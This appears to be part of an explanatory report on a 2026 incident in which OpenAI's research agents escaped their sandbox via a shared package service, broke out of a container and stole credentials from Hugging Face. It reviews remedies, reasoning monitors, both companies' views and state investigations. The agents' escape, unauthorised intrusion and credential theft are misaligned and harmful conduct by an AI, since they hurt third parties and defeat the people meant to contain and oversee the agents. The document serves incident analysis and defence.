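**Removing the shared service.** OpenAI took Artifactory out of its research sandboxes. If it had done so on 5 July instead of rebuilding the service, the agents would have lost the route they used three days later. This is the remedy most likely to have protected Hugging Face, but it does not close every indirect path. OpenAI also ran a web cache that let some workloads read internet pages, and on 26 May agents in an unrelated run used it to create a repository on Hugging Face. A service meant for reading should refuse write requests. Researchers still need packages, which a pre-filled mirror can supply.

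**Two independent network layers.** OpenAI now enforces network limits at the sandbox and in the cluster around it. The sandbox layer worked on 9 July but made no difference, because Artifactory was allowed to connect to outside networks. The second layer could have stopped the breach only if it also restricted Artifactory, for example to a short list of package sources. The public website that agents reached on 8 July would not have been on such a list. The agents might still have found a way through an approved source, so this remedy is strong but less certain than removal.

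**Virtual-machine sandboxes.** OpenAI now requires a small virtual machine around every research workload of this kind. That alone would probably not have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, because the sandbox was already inside a virtual machine and the agents left through a permitted service rather than through the underlying machine. Stronger isolation would have been more useful on 19 July, when agents broke out of one of Artifactory's containers and took over its host. OpenAI's new rules address that kind of escape by also covering supporting software that model output could compromise.

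**Blocking machine credentials.** Hugging Face has closed the metadata service to all workloads. Delinea considers this the most valuable single change, because the machine's credentials let the agents act as the machine and then obtain stronger tokens. OpenAI's account makes that less certain, because it describes a worker's own token as enough to read the connector's secret. If so, the agents could have reached the clusters without the metadata service. Hugging Face also needed to narrow the workers' permissions. The block would have removed one route, but the stored cloud keys and the database password would have remained.

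**Separate credentials for each cluster.** Hugging Face shut down the connector and is rebuilding it. One credential per cluster, each with limited rights, could have confined the agents to the first cluster, though it would not have kept them out of it. If the new credentials are all stored in one secret object, a single read would again give access to every cluster. Separate credentials would also have reduced the clean-up work. Hugging Face replaced every credential in its infrastructure, even on clusters that the agents had never entered, and rebuilt a core cluster from scratch.

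**Faster paging.** At Hugging Face, 4 hours and 16 minutes passed between the first command on a worker and the theft of the 136 keys. An engineer paged within minutes of a good signal might have cut off the workers before the keys were stolen. Faster paging would not have prevented the earlier theft of secrets from a worker's settings, so the engineer would also have had to revoke those secrets.

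OpenAI's responders saw the alert on 27 June and found the run, so speed was not the problem that day. A more important new rule is that, for the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would have stopped the run on 27 June, because the alert was real, and on 19 July it would have stopped the tests by about 12:33, two hours before the theft of the 956 secrets. But OpenAI paused its cyber evaluations in early July and then restarted them with a route still open, so a pause protects outsiders only if somebody tests the boundary before activity resumes.

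OpenAI also says that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company improved those monitors with knowledge of this incident, and they may not do as well on a new one. The same caution applies to its finding that the instructions and software around its public coding product cut attacks on infrastructure to under 1 per cent of their earlier rate. If 200 of 10,000 test runs had included an attempted attack before, one or two might still include one.

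### Ordinary weaknesses or a new kind of threat

Hugging Face considers the weaknesses familiar. In a passage reproduced in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, its engineers list unsafe dataset processing, exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and long-lived credentials, and say a capable human attacker could have exploited the same flaws. Delinea breaks the escalation into 12 steps, ten of which were reads of something the agents could already open, and argues that none required defeating a login.

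OpenAI puts more weight on the models' capabilities. It calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation, and says companies can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and escaped again within two days of its rebuilding, which is hard to explain by careless settings alone.

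OpenAI benefits if outsiders think the models were extraordinary, because its defences then look less negligent and its products more impressive. Hugging Face's admission of ordinary mistakes is more persuasive because it makes the company look worse.

The evidence supports OpenAI's view best for the escape and Hugging Face's for the damage. The agents had to exploit previously unknown flaws to escape the sandbox, although connecting it to a service with internet access was an ordinary design weakness. Once inside Hugging Face, they moved from one worker to several clusters mainly because of permissions that the company could have narrowed at any time.

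The two views also agree on more than they seem to, and neither supports waiting for better models of attack before fixing a shared administrator credential. Hugging Face's engineers think the agents changed the scale of the attack, since they could try thousands of paths, replace the ones that failed and return to earlier leads. A weakness that was once safe to leave for a few months, because nobody was likely to find what it connected to, no longer is. OpenAI's report concludes that least privilege, segregation and strong authentication remain as important as ever.

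### Investigations and California's lawsuit

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew whose models were involved. After OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It was unclear at that point whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

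A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* repeats the coalition's claim that OpenAI "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards. OpenAI says that it never intended to release the model and that only a small number of its staff used it. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena and accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

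The published record supports the criticism that OpenAI had several warnings between late May and early July and restarted its tests without establishing that the sandbox was closed. It does not support the broader word "complete", because OpenAI had outbound controls that refused direct connections, and its tools raised an alert two weeks before the break-in.

California has a particular interest in the breach because OpenAI made security commitments to the state. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared the company's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement, which includes a requirement that an internal committee review the safety and security of each model. By early September 2026 he had opened an investigation into the breach, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. California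 sued OpenAI in November and would have to prove its allegations in court.
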